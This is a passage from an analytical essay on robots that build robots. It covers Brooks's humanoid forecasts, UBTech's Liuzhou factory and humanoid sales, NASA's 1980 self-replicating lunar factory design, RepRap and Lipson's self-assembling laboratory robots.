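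Emergency stops are another problem. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts the power to their motors, but cutting the power to a balancing robot can make it fall on the person who pressed the button. Holson prefers a wheeled robot with arms and a head, which is much less likely to topple. Brooks expects that most successful humanoids will have wheels and that people will still call them humanoids.

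A reader who seemed to speak for Agility commented under the essay that a robot able to work safely beside people in industry was 24 months away, which would be autumn 2027. He called this estimate conservative. Brooks told him not to expect it that soon. Agility's Jonathan Hurst was more cautious in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff* (2026). Asked whether the company's robot Digit could handle any set of stairs or any doorway, he answered, "Not reliably."

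Brooks may well be right about walking robots in homes and hospitals, but this matters little for robots that build robots. The reader from Agility noted that factories can already keep robots and people apart with barriers. Robots on wheels or behind a fence could assemble other robots if their hands were good enough.

### How Brooks keeps score

In his summer 2026 review, Brooks settled seven predictions before their dates had arrived, which left 19 open. In two of the seven, he had predicted that robots would not help elderly people or deliver parcels to the door before 2028. He called both correct 18 months early because nobody had shown a robot that could reliably do even one elderly-care task, or given a plausible demonstration of parcel delivery. This is reasonable because products usually come years after a convincing demonstration, but it would be safer to wait until 2028 before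 counting the predictions as correct.

Brooks also admits mistakes, and most of those he lists came from too much optimism. He expected conversational AI with long-term memory to be in use by 2025, and tourist flights to the edge of space to run more than once a week by 2026. He was luckier in predicting that AI's next big thing would emerge between 2023 and 2027, although he didn't know it would be language models.

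When language models did arrive, he underestimated them. In January 2023, according to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions, Makes New Ones*, he said people were wrong to see ChatGPT as a sign that everything had changed. He expected the novelty to wear off once people tried to build real systems with it. These statements weren't on his 2018 list, so they don't lower his score, but both look poor given what language models have since done in mathematics and software.

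His most debatable practice is labelling some outcomes "hemming and hawing", which he does when something seems to have happened sooner than he predicted but, in his view, isn't what people had promised. In 2018 he wrote that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service that let passengers choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Many passengers would say that Waymo, Google's sister company, already offers one. Brooks objects that Waymo's staff still give the cars instructions remotely, and contrasts this with Robust.AI's robots, which run without remote operators.

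He has a point, since in 2018 "driverless" meant that no person was involved. But the category lets him decide afterwards what a prediction meant. He could use it again in 2036 if robots did skilled work with occasional remote help. He also relaxed a definition in a way that made one of his predictions more likely to fail, by counting Waymo's service as driverless when he judged his prediction that 50 large US cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028.

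"No earlier than" predictions are also hard to score fairly. They fail if the event happens before the date, but count as correct however long it takes after that. A person who said "no earlier than next year" about every distant technology would rarely be wrong and would tell us almost nothing. A proper score needs a probability. If Brooks meant that he was 90 percent sure, the usual method squares the error, giving a penalty of 0.01 (0.1²) for each correct prediction and 0.81 (0.9²) for each wrong one. Somebody who answered 50 percent to everything would always get 0.25. Brooks could beat that fairly easily, since he would only need fewer than 30 percent of his predictions to fail.

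Brooks's record is more informative when compared with those of people who made forecasts about the same technology at the time. He does well against Musk, whose dates for Optimus have mostly been too early. His record is therefore a good reason to doubt a company that promises a capable robot in two years, but a weaker guide to whether it will take eight years or 20. His prediction that dexterous hands will be generally available between 2030 and 2040 is more useful because it will be wrong if they arrive either earlier or later.

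Scoring the prediction for 2036 would require a definition of "pathetic". One fair test would be to give robots on sale in 2036 twenty unfamiliar assembly jobs, with no remote help, and compare their speed and error rate with those of trained workers. Brooks is probably right that these robots will fall well short of people across the full range of manual work. Touch sensors are still crude, the best results come from short laboratory tasks, and nobody has shown that sensitive jointed fingers can survive years of factory work.

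"Pathetic" will probably be too harsh a word for many individual factory jobs, though. Brooks expects large markets for special-purpose grippers. He notes that suction grippers have become much better at picking objects out of jumbled piles, partly because packaging firms choose plastics that the suction won't tear. A company that wants robots to assemble its robots could similarly adapt the parts, using connectors that are easy to grip and screws that a simple tool can drive.

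## The UBTech factory where humanoids help to build humanoids

On 12 September 2026 the Chinese company UBTech opened a factory in Liuzhou, in the southern region of Guangxi, where some of its robots help to produce others. The plant makes two families of industrial humanoids, the legged Walker S and the wheeled Cruzr. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026) reports that the factory can make 10,000 robots a year and finish one every ten minutes.

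The robots in Liuzhou do much more modest jobs than copying themselves. UBTech describes their work as "robots building robots", and some newspapers took the phrase literally. The Polish daily Rzeczpospolita wrote that the machines were entering a cycle of self-copying.

### What the Cruzr robots do

*每10分钟下线1台 机器人造机器人！优必选超级智慧工厂年规划产能超万台* (张 and 刘, 2026) describes the work in most detail. Two models, the Cruzr Y1 and the Cruzr S2, unload pallets, stack boxes, carry material around the building and feed it to the line. They use 3D vision to handle shifted boxes and unfamiliar stack shapes, where an arm programmed to reach for a fixed spot could fail.

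People and other machines put the robots together. Each half-built robot sits on a mount that turns 360 degrees, so workers and machines can reach it from every side. Robot arms designed to work next to people help with assembly, lifting aids support heavy parts, and driverless vehicles deliver supplies. Each robot contains more than 2,000 screws of over 50 types. A separate system supplies the screws, sets the tightening force and records the result. Kiến Thức's *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người* reports that the arms help workers drive the screws. Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu* reports that people and specialised equipment still do much of the precision assembly.

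This division of labour makes sense given what humanoids can do today. A humanoid that tightened 99.9 percent of screws correctly would still leave about two bad ones in every robot, whereas a box placed a centimetre off target usually causes no trouble. Even loading workpieces into a machine and unloading them is difficult. UBTECH's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports a 75 percent success rate for the company's vision-language-action model on such tasks in the laboratory. Loading and unloading is finer work than moving boxes, so the robots in Liuzhou may well do better at their own jobs.

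The humanoid workers that UBTech names are all on wheels. The company planned the building from scratch with simulation software from Siemens, so it could choose the best machine for each job. It chose wheeled humanoids for some of the carrying, and robot arms, vehicles and turntables for nearly everything else. UBTech gave its humanoids little of the assembly even though it has a marketing reason to use its own products, which suggests that a factory designed to make robots has limited use for the human shape.

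MixNews, a Latvian news site, points out that UBTech has not disclosed how much of the work its robots do on their own. The reports of the opening, which draw heavily on the company's statement, also leave out how many people and Cruzr robots work at the factory and how often a person has to step in.

### What ten minutes per robot means

UBTech designed the line to produce one robot every ten minutes. At that rate, the planned capacity of 10,000 robots a year would take about 1,670 hours. One eight-hour shift on 250 working days gives 2,000 hours, so a single daily shift would be enough. If the line ran nonstop all year, it would make more than 52,000 robots.

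The interval is not the time needed to build a robot. Many robots are under construction at once, and a simple rule connects the quantities:

robots in progress = robots finished per hour × hours each one spends in the plant.

Global Times' *Robots building robots* reports that every finished robot is tested for more than four hours. If six robots leave per hour, at least 24 must be in testing at any moment. If the whole process took 30 hours, which is only a guess, the plant would have 180 robots in progress. Its automated store holds 112 finished robots, less than 19 hours of production at full speed, so the plant would need a steady stream of buyers.

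UBTech has reached its capacity target early, at least nominally. In November 2025, it aimed for a capacity of 5,000 robots a year by 2026 and 10,000 by 2027, according to AAP's *UBTECH Humanoid Robot Walker S2 Begins Mass Production and Delivery*. In a post reproduced in NDTV's *One Robot Every 10 Minutes*, the company celebrates going "from 1,000 to 10,000 units" in less than nine months. This compares its past output with its current capacity.

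### Robots in other robot factories

1X, which makes a home humanoid called Neo, also uses its robots to help build more of them, at a factory in Hayward, California. TechRadar's *Ces robots humanoïdes commencent déjà à se fabriquer entre eux* describes a company video of the factory, where 200 people work in 5,400 square metres. People attach limbs to robots hanging from racks, most of which already have their heads on. Finished Neos carry, sort and collect parts such as gears and pulleys.

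1X makes important parts itself and weaves the robot's soft fabric cover, so it does more of its own manufacturing than UBTech appears to do in Liuzhou. But people and conventional machine tools make those parts. A promotional video of about three minutes is not enough to establish whether the Neos work full shifts or whether anyone was controlling them.

Figure has announced the most ambitious plan of the three companies. It wants its humanoids to assemble parts of other humanoids at its own factory, BotQ, and to carry materials between workstations. If Figure's robots regularly do assembly there, that will be better evidence for self-replication than anything UBTech or 1X has shown, but the announcement is not evidence that the robots can do this work.

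Another plant, designed to build 10,000 humanoids a year, opened in the southern Chinese city of Foshan in March 2026. Its promoters called the line fully automated, but according to the industry blog Xpert.Digital, people there still wire sensitive electronics by hand, adjust the workstations and clamp the finished robots into the test equipment.

Non-humanoid robots have for years been further along in building other robots. Qiu (2023) visited a line in Foshan that the appliance maker Midea and its German partner Kuka had opened that January. An orange robot arm tightened screws on the chassis of a grey one, and a manager said the line kept running after the staff went home. The Swiss-Swedish company ABB also uses robots to build robots, at a $150 million plant in Shanghai. The arms on the Midea line did a harder part of the job in 2023 than the Cruzr robots do now, and nobody concluded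 from this that industrial arms would soon reproduce without human help.

### Where the parts come from

The published descriptions of the Liuzhou plant cover subassembly, final assembly, testing and storage. None mentions winding motors, cutting gears or making battery cells, so the plant appears to assemble parts made elsewhere.

Joints are among a humanoid's most important parts. A typical one combines a motor, gears, a driver that controls the current and an encoder that measures the angle. UBTech develops its own joints, but robot makers can also buy them complete. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that YOYO Technology, a specialist in such joints, signed an agreement in April for a plant in the eastern city of Wuxi with 30 automated lines and an output of 3 million joints a year. UBTech's Walker C1 can move in 53 independent ways. If each of those movements required one such joint,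 the Wuxi plant could supply enough joints for about 57,000 of these robots a year.

The motors usually contain strong magnets made with rare-earth metals, and China makes roughly nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for several rare earths and for magnets that contain them, and Musk told investors that this had affected Optimus. An American factory staffed entirely by robots would still stop if the magnets did not arrive.

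Chinese firms also have an advantage in more ordinary parts. Sözcü lists batteries, gearboxes, bearings, electronics and sensors among the parts UBTech can get within China. Pang Jianxin, a UBTech vice president, told the Global Times that without Chinese suppliers it would be extremely hard to mass-produce complex components at a competitive cost.

Humanoids have begun to appear in a few of the factories that make these parts. According to MERICS's *UBTech*, the American chipmaker Texas Instruments has bought Walker S2 robots for its semiconductor plants, and UBTech uses Texas Instruments components in its robots. *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026) reports that the robot maker Galbot announced in March that its wheeled, two-armed S1 had passed acceptance tests on a production line at the large Chinese battery maker CATL.

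| Part | Who makes it | What humanoids are known to do |
|---|---|---|
| Magnets | Specialist firms, mostly Chinese | Nothing |
| Motors, gears and joint electronics | Specialists and some robot makers, on conventional machines | Neo sorts and carries gears at 1X |
| Batteries | Battery companies | Galbot's S1 has passed tests on a CATL line |
| Cameras and other sensors | Electronics suppliers | Nothing |
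| Chips | Nvidia for Neo; Texas Instruments and Chinese firms for UBTech | Texas Instruments is trying out Walker S2 |
| Hands | Robot makers and specialists | Nothing |
| Complete robot | UBTech in Liuzhou | Cruzr unloads, stacks, feeds and carries |

"Nothing" here means that no company has announced such work, though some trials may be secret. Other kinds of robots already make many of these parts, and people set up and repair those robots.

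### How many humanoids UBTech sells

Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that UBTech sold 16,123 humanoids in the first half of 2026. A reader who compares this figure with the new factory's planned capacity would think the company was already exceeding it. Rzeczpospolita went further and wrote that this many humanoids had come off the assembly lines.

But about 94 percent of them were small. HK01's *2026年上半年人形機械人銷量TOP10 優必選出貨逾1.6萬台位居榜首* splits the total into 921 full-size robots and 15,202 others. UBTech's interim report confirms the 921 and gives revenue for both groups. The full-size robots brought in 590.3 million yuan, or about 641,000 yuan (some $90,000) each, including services. The small ones, among them an educational robot called Wukong, brought in 32.7 million yuan, or roughly $300 each, which is too little for a robot that could unload pallets.

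The interim report also states that full-size sales rose by 1,947 percent from a year earlier, which implies that the company sold only 45 in the first half of 2025. Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* gives sales of 1,079 for the whole of 2025, so the company must have sold about 1,034 in the second half. Full-size sales therefore fell by 11 percent between then and the first half of 2026. The year-on-year growth rate doesn't show this fall, which may simply reflect customers taking more deliveries towards the end of the year.

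At its pace in the first half of 2026, UBTech would sell about 1,840 full-size robots a year, less than a fifth of what the Liuzhou plant could make, so demand looks like a tighter limit than assembly capacity. However, 杨 reports that UBTech's managers raised their 2026 forecast for the Walker S from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. Even if all 921 robots sold in the first half were Walkers, UBTech would have to ship over four times as many in the second half to meet that forecast.

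### The market and its prices

Counterpoint counted just over 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly 300 percent more than a year earlier. Two Chinese companies made three-quarters of these, with about 9,700 from Agibot and more than 7,000 from Unitree. Counterpoint expects shipments to exceed 50,000 for the full year, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*.

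Other counts differ because there is no agreed definition of a humanoid. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites one total of 19,100 worldwide and another of over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. An industry alliance ranked UBTech first with its 16,123 robots, while Counterpoint ranked it fourth with about 4.4 percent of the market. That share is roughly 970 robots, so Counterpoint seems to have left out small robots. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports that Unitree objects to rivals counting robots on wheels. Unitree's definition would exclude the wheeled Cruzr robots in Liuzhou.

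According to Counterpoint figures reported by El Diario Web, 33.6 percent of the robots went to entertainment, 27 percent to data collection and research, and 19 percent to guiding visitors or shoppers. Manufacturing took 12.8 percent and logistics 4.9 percent, together only about 3,900 robots worldwide. One large order from a carmaker could change that total noticeably.

Prices for small humanoids have fallen quickly. Unitree's full-size H1 cost about $90,000 in 2023, its child-sized G1 started at $16,000 in 2024, and the lighter R1 started at $5,900 in 2025. Much of the drop comes from building smaller robots, and the cheapest versions have no working fingers. The roughly $90,000 that UBTech earns per full-size robot is a better guide to the price of a humanoid for factory work. Unitree's results suggest that the market is getting harder. The Standard's *Unitree swings to profit of 274m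 yuan in H1* reports that Unitree's revenue rose 49 percent in the first half of 2026, slower than in earlier years, and that the company blamed the slowdown on more competition and less enthusiasm for the industry.

### Half as fast as a person

In January 2026, UBTech said its Walker S2 was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. The company wants to reach 80 percent by 2027.

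A slow robot can still pay for itself if it works long hours. The Walker S2 can change its own battery in about three minutes, so it does not have to stand at a charger. A robot that costs 641,000 yuan and lasts five years costs about 128,000 yuan a year. If a worker costs 100,000 yuan a year for one eight-hour shift, a robot working one shift at half human speed does work worth only 50,000 yuan a year. Working 20 hours a day, it replaces 1.25 workers, worth 125,000 yuan, and almost breaks even. At 80 percent of human speed, the same hours replace two workers, worth 200,000 yuan, which is well above the robot's cost. The calculation leaves out repairs, electricity and the wages of whoever helps when the robot gets stuck. It also assumes that the factory has enough work to fill the extra hours.

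The best-known trial outside the robot makers' own plants was at BMW, where the Figure 02's job was to position sheet-metal parts for welding, MixNews reports. It worked on about 30,000 cars in ten months, or about 140 per working day. That is a real factory's pace, but people still had to set up the workstation, maintain the machinery and deal with failures.

### How far this is from closure

The humanoids in Liuzhou make none of their own parts, so by that measure their closure is zero. They don't seem to assemble the parts either. The robot in the NASA team's fuse example plugs in the fuse, whereas a Cruzr only delivers the box. No humanoid at UBTech or 1X has publicly reached even Phase A of the NASA programme, in which a robot assembles a duplicate of itself. The Liuzhou factory does turn supplied parts into working robots, but it needs its human staff to do so.

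The share of human labour that robots replace is a fairer measure. Suppose a humanoid takes 400 hours of human work, from mining to final testing, and 60 of those hours are spent in the assembly plant. If robots took over a quarter of the plant's work, they would replace 15 hours, or less than 4 percent of the total, and even if they took over all of it, they would replace only 15 percent. The real figures are unknown, but with so many bought-in parts, most of the labour must take place at suppliers, and a fully automated factory in Liuzhou would not replace it.

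This makes the trials at Texas Instruments and CATL more relevant to self-replication than the slogan in Liuzhou. If humanoids spread through chip, battery and motor plants, each new robot would take less human work to make, even if no robot ever built another from start to finish. For now the trials are small, and these industries are already heavily automated with non-humanoid machines. The jobs people still do there include repairs and changeovers, which are much harder than carrying boxes.

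UBTech could plausibly hand most of the carrying in its own plant to robots within a few years, especially if it reaches its speed target. That forecast does not extend to assembly. The first real step towards Phase A would be a humanoid that routinely wired another humanoid's arm, fast and well enough for the company to send its human workers elsewhere.

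## NASA's 1980 design for a factory that copies itself

UBTech's factory in Liuzhou appears to build robots from bought-in parts. In the summer of 1980, a small team working for NASA designed a factory that would start from raw materials instead. Its 100 tonnes of machinery would land on the Moon and build a second factory from lunar soil, using sunlight for energy. The design fills a long chapter of the report by Freitas and Gilbreath, which also describes the fuse robot and the four-phase programme.

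The design was meant to make industry in space affordable. At a NASA workshop in June 1979, one group considered how to make a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon, starting with a 100-tonne payload. The group estimated that an ordinary factory would take 6,000 years, while a factory that first copied itself would take less than 20. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, NASA's head, Robert Frosch, said in a speech that year that the technology already existed and developing such a machine would take "a decade or so". The leaders of the 1980 study still planned to avoid self-replication because it was controversial. Frosch joined the discussions in the third week and insisted that the study address it, and four participants, including Robert Freitas, broke away to form their own team.

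### The seed factory

The 100 tonnes of machinery are a seed factory, the first set of machines from which a self-replicating industry would grow. The seed would work like this:

1. Mining robots scrape up soil and carry it to the factory.
2. A chemical plant separates the minerals and treats them with hydrofluoric acid to extract metals and other elements.
3. A casting robot makes plaster moulds for aluminium and magnesium parts, and lasers cut and finish the castings.
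4. Assembly robots fit the parts together and inspect the results.
5. Mobile robots carry the finished units to the edge of the factory and install them.

The factory would start as a disc 120 metres across, under a roof of solar cells, and grow outwards. It could also build new seed factories and send them elsewhere.

| Part of the seed | Estimated mass in tonnes |
|---|---|
| Navigation beacons | 1 |
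| Paving robots | 12 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Chemical plant | 15.3–76.4 |
| Parts fabrication | 0.1–20.4 |
| Fixed assembly robots, warehouse and transport vehicles | 2.1–3.2 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Solar roof | 22 |
| Total | 63.1–145.6 |

Freitas and Gilbreath estimate that the factory would need 1.7 megawatts of power, within a range of about 0.5 to 11.5. The team chose 100 tonnes as a mass that about four Apollo missions could have landed, then checked that the machinery would roughly fit, rather than calculating the figure from first principles. The lower total in the table also leaves out the equipment for making electronics, which Freitas and Gilbreath put at 3 tonnes. That total allows only 137 kilograms for all parts fabrication.

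The mobile assembly and repair robots, whose work most resembles what a humanoid might do, make up only 4 of the factory's 100 tonnes. That share allows a rough check on Musk's "von Neumann probe" of a million Optimus robots and a gigawatt of solar power. At 60 kilograms each, the robots would weigh 60,000 tonnes. If they were also 4 percent of the total mass, the whole industry would weigh 1.5 million tonnes and need about 25 gigawatts to copy itself as fast as the NASA factory. With one gigawatt, copying would take about 25 times as long.

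### How fast it would grow

The planned replication time was one "working year". The NASA report's growth table counts each working year as two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle during the two-week lunar nights. The seed would first need one working year to unpack, so after *T* working years there would be 2^(*T* − 1) factories, each making 100 tonnes of products a year.

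After ten working years, or 20 calendar years, this gives 512 factories and 51,200 tonnes a year. Yet Freitas and Gilbreath write that output could reach about a million tonnes a year in "just 10 years". They get this figure by assuming that all existing factories work together to build the next one, so each new factory starts contributing sooner. Under their formula, the *N*th factory takes 1/*N* years to build, and there are 12,367 factories after ten working years.

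The idea is sound, but the formula overestimates growth. It implies that the second factory is finished in half a year, although the first factory, working alone, takes a full year to build it. Even if every new machine started work the moment it was ready, the number of factories would grow like continuously compounded interest, to about *e*⁹, or 8,100.

### Counting the elements

Could the factory get everything it needs from lunar soil? The team answered this for chemical elements by calculating how much soil the factory would have to process to obtain enough of each one. For an element *n*, the "extraction ratio" is

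*Rₙ* = *Oₙ* / (*Eₙ* × *Iₙ*),

where *Oₙ* is the element's share of the finished product, *Iₙ* is its share of the soil, and *Eₙ* is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers. The team set *Eₙ* at 0.93 for every element.

As an invented example, suppose half of the factory's mass is aluminium and 1 percent is copper. Lunar soil is 6.8 percent aluminium, so each kilogram of factory requires 0.5 / (0.93 × 0.068), or about 8 kilograms of soil, for its aluminium. The soil contains only 14.4 parts per million of copper, so the same kilogram of factory requires about 750 kilograms of soil for its copper. If the plant extracts all the elements from the same soil, the element that requires the most soil determines how much the plant has to dig.

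The team applied this method to three lists of elements. Complete closure required 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product for the 84 elements that American industry used, but only 45 kilograms for the 18 elements in the team's own design, partly because that design used aluminium wire insulated with spun rock. In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil were enough for more than 90 percent closure. The last few percent required between ten and a thousand times as much soil, so Freitas and Gilbreath suggest that importing 5 to 10 percent of the mass from Earth may be cheaper.

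If it processed 14 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of product, the hypothetical factory would get all the aluminium it needed but less than 2 percent of the copper. Its closure by mass would still be about 99 percent, even though it would have almost no copper for its motors.

The method also does not measure whether the factory could make the parts. Silicon counts as easy to obtain because it makes up a fifth of lunar soil, but making a chip requires extremely pure silicon and machines that can draw microscopic patterns on it. The 90 to 96 percent closure that Freitas and Gilbreath cite comes from earlier studies of space factories that did not copy themselves, not from this method.

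### A million parts and the chips

The team would have needed a complete parts list to prove that the factory could make all its own parts. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the NASA report, estimates that such an analysis would take tens of thousands of working hours even for the simplest systems, while the whole summer study took about 10,000. The team therefore argued only that the factory could plausibly make all its parts, because complicated machines consist mostly of common items such as bolts, shafts, springs and pipes, which four basic processes could produce.

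If its parts averaged 100 grams each, the seed would have about a million of them, of perhaps a thousand kinds. The casting robot would prepare moulds for 100 parts every 52 minutes, or about one every 30 seconds, all year. Plaster moulds can be accurate to about a tenth of a millimetre on small parts, which is good enough for a bracket, but a precision ball bearing has to be accurate to a few thousandths of a millimetre or better. The lasers would have to provide the extra accuracy, and any error in the machines that make bearings could carry over into the machines of the next factory.

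Each machine added to fill a gap can create new gaps. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, by Freitas and Ralph Merkle, compares this problem to writing a sentence that correctly counts its own letters. Correcting one letter's count from "five" to "six" changes the counts of several others, so the writer has to keep revising until every count is right.

Electronics are the hardest parts for the factory to make. The chip-making plant would weigh 7 tonnes according to the appendix, more than twice the figure in the main report. The space engineer George Friedman, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, points out that it takes many tonnes of equipment to make a few ounces of chips, which is why chips are the first thing everyone plans to import.

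A chip plant's weight is a smaller obstacle than the variety of its parts. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a machine 35,000 times as heavy as its product, finishing one product a minute, would make its own weight in chips in 24 days, so one plant could serve many factories. But the plant consists mostly of things other than chips, such as lenses, vacuum pumps and systems for purifying chemicals, and a replicating industry would have to make all of these as well.

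### Ten doublings and 4,092 tonnes

If the factory reaches 96 percent closure by mass, each 100-tonne copy needs 4 tonnes of imported parts. Ten doublings turn one factory into 1,024, of which 1,023 are copies, so the imports total 4,092 tonnes.

| Closure by mass | Imports per copy | Imports for 1,023 copies | New factory per tonne imported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 10,230 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
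| 96% | 4 tonnes | 4,092 tonnes | 25 tonnes |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 1,023 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| 99.9% | 0.1 tonnes | 102 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes |

If each new factory imports only 4 percent of its mass, the imported parts for 25 factories weigh as much as one whole factory. But the number of factories can keep doubling only if deliveries double too. The tenth doubling alone requires 2,048 tonnes of parts, about half of the 4,092 tonnes needed for all ten. If rockets bring 100 tonnes a year, delivering the total takes about 41 years, although the factories could otherwise complete ten doublings in 20. Once the factories have used up any stockpile, they can add only 25 copies a year in total, however many factories there are.

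The table also shows why the last few percent of closure are worth so much effort. Going from 96 to 99 percent lets the same deliveries support four times as many copies.

On Earth, transport is cheap, and suppliers' output limits growth. If every robot needs a set of chips and chipmakers expand by 20 percent a year, the number of robots can grow faster than that only until they use up the spare supply. After that, faster growth requires robots that use fewer chips or help build chip plants.

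### What happened to the proposal

The team recommended that NASA begin work on a small laboratory demonstration at once and have a factory on the Moon early in the twenty-first century. Frosch left when the government changed in 1981, and the new leadership chose not to fund the plan. Georg von Tiesenhausen, a member of the team, proposed another study, but apparently nothing came of it. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes Friedman's recollection that robotics managers told him replication was too difficult, would take too long to develop and was unnecessary for their missions. Frosch's forecast of "a decade or so" was therefore never properly tested, and the technology may have been less ready than he thought.

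Later designers mostly made the problem easier. In 1995 Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed colonies of small robots that would run on electrified tracks in a desert and extract only the ten most common elements from the topsoil. In 2021 Olivia Borgue and Andreas Hein designed a space probe that would copy 70 percent of its own mass and carry chips, solar cells and other circuitry from Earth. Each tonne of parts from Earth would therefore be enough for only about 3.3 tonnes of new probe, and replication would end when those parts ran out.

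The biggest change was to stop requiring the first factory to copy itself. In 2012, Philip Metzger and three NASA colleagues argued for starting with simple machines, remotely controlled from Earth, that could make only crude parts. Each generation of machines would make a larger share of the next, while Earth supplied the rest. Their model suggested that as little as 12 tonnes of landed equipment could be enough, and that the industry could become self-sufficient in 20 to 40 years. Humanoid robots would do much of the work.

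This plan is more believable than NASA's because each step produces something useful and engineers can learn from it what to improve. It also postpones the hardest parts. A small industry can afford to import many of its parts, but a large one cannot, so closure has to rise as the industry grows. The model's result therefore depends on assumptions about how quickly each generation improves, and nobody has tested these on the Moon.

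### The printer that prints part of itself

RepRap is the best-known machine that makes part of itself. Adrian Bowyer started the project at the University of Bath in 2005 to develop a 3D printer that could print plastic parts for other printers. Early versions could print about half of their own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. The owner had to buy the motors, electronics and metal rods, then assemble the printer by hand.

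RepRap still spread quickly. The project estimated that people had built about 4,500 of the printers in two and a half years. If they all descended from one machine, the number doubled about every two and a half months. A partial replicator can therefore multiply fast when the parts it can't make are cheap and thousands of people are willing to assemble the copies.

But RepRap's success did not lead to closure. Most home printers now come from ordinary factories. A mould can make a plastic part in seconds, while a printer may need hours, so a company that only wants more printers has no reason to prefer a machine that copies itself.

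### What specialists see as the obstacle

Freitas and Merkle wrote in 2004 that the technology for self-replicating hardware already existed, citing many designs and a few small laboratory machines. They see no logical obstacle to complete closure and, like the NASA report, point to existing industry as proof. Critics reply that existing industry depends on people. Freitas and Merkle answer that an industry that makes all its own equipment is self-replicating, whoever controls it.

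That is a fair answer about materials, but it doesn't address whether machines can do the work, which matters most here. Another of their examples has a similar weakness. Ford's River Rouge plant near Detroit took in ore, coal and rubber and turned out finished cars, with nearly complete closure for car parts. But to replicate, it would also have had to make its own presses, furnaces and railway, and robots would have had to replace its workers.

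Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, thinks the electric motor is the key to self-replication. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* (Ellery, 2020) describes work on printing motors from basic materials. *Self Replicating Machines on the Moon* argues that a system that can print motors and their control electronics can build any kind of robot, because the structural parts are relatively easy to make. This would close a gap RepRap left open, but a printed motor also has to be strong and efficient enough to drive the machine that prints the next one.

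*More Recent Developments* recommends a 2020 review by Matthew Moses and Gregory Chirikjian, which covers physical replicators up to 2019. Moses and Chirikjian treat replication from raw materials as a goal engineers have not yet reached, and they expect new manufacturing methods such as 3D printing to help. Neither they nor Ellery focuses mainly on making machines more intelligent.

### What better AI would change

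Intelligence would still help a great deal with some of the work the 1980 team could not do, most clearly the missing parts list. The 20,000 hours of analysis it requires would take one engineer about ten years, but many copies of a capable AI could share the work and finish within days. They could also look for designs that use fewer elements and fewer kinds of parts, as the team did when it chose aluminium wire.

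The team estimated that the computer controlling the factory would need 272 gigabits of memory, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits in a phone. The factory also needs software that can recognise a jammed hopper or a cracked mould and work out a repair. General AI models that plan, check and try again, as Claude did with Apple's robot arm, make automatic control much more realistic than it was in 1980.

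AI cannot increase the amount of copper in the soil or extract it without energy. It could design a simpler chip plant, but somebody or something would still have to build it, and early versions would probably fail in ways that no simulation had predicted. If a factory takes a year to copy itself, the Fertility Test takes two years even if everything works the first time, because the copy must build a copy too. Each serious design error could add another year or more.

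To pass this test by 2036 with a NASA-type factory, a team would therefore need a nearly finished seed by about 2033, even on Earth, without the Moon's two-week nights. No known project is close to building one. A partly closed industry that buys its chips and bearings is much more likely by then, and its growth would depend on how many of those parts it could buy.

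## Laboratory robots that assemble copies of themselves

Hod Lipson, a roboticist formerly at Cornell and now at Columbia University, has spent two decades on an extreme version of partly closed replication, in which small robots assemble copies of themselves entirely from supplied parts. The robots look nothing like people and have almost no intelligence, but they have been built, unlike NASA's lunar factory.

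### Four cubes on a table

*Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) presented the first of these robots, a stack of four cubes. Each cube is about 10 centimetres wide and has two halves that swivel against each other, with electromagnets on its faces. It contains a motor and the complete program for copying the stack.

A Cornell press release, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), describes how a stack of four cubes copies itself. The stack bends over and sets its top cube on the table. The other three cubes then fetch new cubes from "feeding stations" and add them to the first. Because a stack can't reach over another of the same height, the unfinished copy helps by bending and standing itself up. Copying takes about two and a half minutes. According to a figure caption reproduced by the blogger pmokeefe (2005) in *Robotics*, people intervened only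 to refill the two feeding stations.

The robot therefore needed no steering, but it depended heavily on its surroundings. The table supplied its electricity, and the new cubes had to be in the right places. For this reason, Lipson argues that self-replication is a matter of degree. According to the press release, rabbits replicate well in a forest, poorly in a desert and abysmally in deep space. The German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse had a similar idea in 1967, according to *More Recent Developments*. He used the word "frame" for everything a replicator needs from outside itself, and considered a machine more autonomous the simpler its frame was.

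Lipson's group later proposed a numerical measure of replication. *Simplicity may be key to robotic self-reproduction* (2007) explains that a system scores lower if its copies are imperfect, if it needs very specific conditions or a lot of outside help, or if it has only a few parts. The four cubes would do poorly on the last two counts. In *New Robots Clone Themselves*, Lipson told Live Science that larger stacks were possible in principle but difficult in practice.

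### Robots that absorb parts

Lipson next tried letting robots grow. Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Metabolism*, built a motorised bar called a Truss Link, which weighs 280 grams and extends from 28 to 43 centimetres. Magnets at its ends let it attach to other bars at almost any angle. A single bar can only crawl forwards and backwards, but three can form a triangle that steers around obstacles, and six can form a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base. In one experiment, a tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster on a downhill slope. In another, a robot dropped a bar that was shutting down as if its battery were empty, and replaced it with one it had found.

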